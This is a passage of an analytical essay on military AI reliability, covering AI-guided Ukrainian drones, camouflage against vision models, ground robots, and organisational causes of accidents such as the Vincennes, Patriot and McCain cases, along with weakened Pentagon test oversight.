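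Ukraine has also used such drones on a large scale. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a tiny share of the nearly two million it built that year. An unnamed defence source in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said that by September 2026 Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The journalist David Axe argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem. Ukraine would be unlikely to keep using the guidance in wartime if it usually failed.

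This success contradicts a simple expectation that learned vision will break down in combat, but it is easier to understand given how little the software has to do. A person has already chosen the target, so the software only has to follow something it registered moments earlier for a few hundred metres. It also replaces a pilot who may have lost the video feed altogether, and a failure usually means losing one cheap drone.

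The results are worse when the software has to find the target. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective in massive offensives, when targets are in the open. CSIS reports that AI software can counter decoys and camouflage, but its list of continuing problems includes camouflaged targets, fast-moving targets, and sensors that malfunction in harsh weather. Matviyuk is more convincing on this point because he was describing a weakness in his own industry's products.

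Some users had doubts about self-guidance too. A drone operator told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw" and bad at handling vehicles on uneven ground. In the same article, the head of a technology company said fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, had proved far more effective.

### Striped trucks and retraining

In June 2026, photographs showed Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes, apparently to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the images used to train the drones' software. Engineers would have to retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians could then change the pattern, and a truck with black-and-white swirls had already appeared.

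No published figures show whether the stripes work. Paint is cheap, so its use is weak evidence that it protects a truck well. The effect should also depend on whether a person or software chooses the target. A person can easily recognise a striped truck and mark it, after which the software only has to follow it. Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed technology initiative, says a human always authorises a strike. The stripes will matter more if armies hand the search over to software.

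According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies prepare for such changes by training small models on small sets of images so they can update the models quickly. Brave1 says it is "continuously adapting" but gives no details, such as whether an update takes days or weeks. Gathering pictures of a new pattern may take longer than the training.

Fast retraining has its own risks. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that repeatedly tuning a model for one setting can make it worse in others, even those in its original training data, but offers no trial results to support this. Making the detector more flexible is also risky. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that software trained on military buses should not apply that label to school buses.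 Some apparent brittleness in weapons may therefore be deliberate caution.

### Ground robots

A ground robot is the closest military equivalent of a self-driving car, but the war in Ukraine has produced little evidence about robots that drive themselves. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People steered the robots remotely as they cleared mines and fired machine guns. CSIS describes the attack as a success, but adds that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to explore autonomous navigation on the ground, where a vehicle must deal with obstacles that a drone can fly over.

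Enemy action is also a major cause of losses. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, cites Ukrainian military reports from early 2026 that Russian drones were attacking ground robots on supply routes. Better driving software would only partly protect robots from such attacks.

### Faults in the algorithm or in the organisation

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) looks for the causes of military accidents in how armed forces buy, test and update software, not just in the software itself or the crew. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that soldiers usually get to comment only at the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. He studied three sets of accidents and one success, using declassified documents and interviews.

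In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how quickly an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare successive readings during combat. An engineer with combat experience had argued in the 1970s for displaying this rate, but his managers overruled him. The system also gave the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew, which may have added to the confusion.

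The Patriot air defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. It shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, and its radar locked on to another American aircraft, whose pilot then destroyed the Patriot's radar site. The algorithm was part of the problem, because it could mistake aircraft for missiles. But testers had already identified one such error, and nobody had corrected it or included it in operators' training.

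The Army had also prepared the Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but in the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft flights, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If Patriot batteries had tracked every flight and mistaken only one in 5,000 for a missile, they would have had about eight false alarms, nearly as many as the real attacks. The Army later required a person to decide whether to fire at aircraft, but usually left defence against ballistic missiles automatic.

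Ding's third case is the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which hit a tanker in 2017 after its crew became confused about which station controlled the ship. Ten sailors died. The Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own experts on how people use equipment. In the successful case, the Air Force's software for scheduling the 2021 Kabul airlift began to fail under the load, and a team in close contact with the software's users made a series of repairs within 12 hours.

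These cases support Ding's view that an organisation can leave a known fault in place for years. Uber's weak safety culture had a similar effect in Tempe. But Ding chose the cases to illustrate competing theories of accidents, so they can't show how often poor purchasing leads to accidents, and a scheduling program is a poor comparison for a weapon. None of the accidents involved machine learning. A better display would not have lowered the Air Force missile detector's confidence in its wrong answers. Frequent updates can also add faults, as Waymo's did with school buses.

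In a more recent disaster, a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, killing at least 168 people. Members of Congress asked whether Maven, which uses Anthropic's Claude model to help rank targets, had selected the school, but the strike may have had little to do with an algorithm. Air Force Times cites unnamed sources who attributed it to old coordinates that did not reflect the school's presence, and former officials who blamed people, not AI. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also points to ageing target databases. The Pentagon had given no official explanation when Air Force Times published its account in March.

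### What nobody counts

Armed forces usually investigate their own accidents. Ding says that officers on the investigating boards tend to avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the system. The 153-page official report on the *Vincennes* mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis. Unusually, the NTSB also investigated the *McCain* collision, presumably because the ship hit a civilian tanker. The Navy first blamed the crew, but the NTSB found that the touch-screen design had made their errors more likely.

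DOT&E is independent of the programs it tests, but its main job is to judge weapons rather than investigate accidents. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and the number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but identified no case. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon cited operational security, but POGO, a group that monitors the US government, found the files still online in August and republished them.

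Waymo's crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. No comparable figure exists for Ukraine's drones. CSIS gives a hit rate but doesn't say how many launches it is based on, and Rozouvan gives a number of Hornets without reporting how often they hit. Self-guidance makes such a rate harder to measure, because it matters most after the video link has failed, when the pilot can no longer see what the drone hits.

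A hit rate also leaves out the error that matters most to civilians, which is a weapon hitting them instead of its target. If 75 of 100 drones hit their targets, the other 25 may have landed in fields or struck something else. Ukraine's mid-range drones attack trucks on roads that civilians also use, and no published figure shows how many of the misses hit a civilian vehicle.
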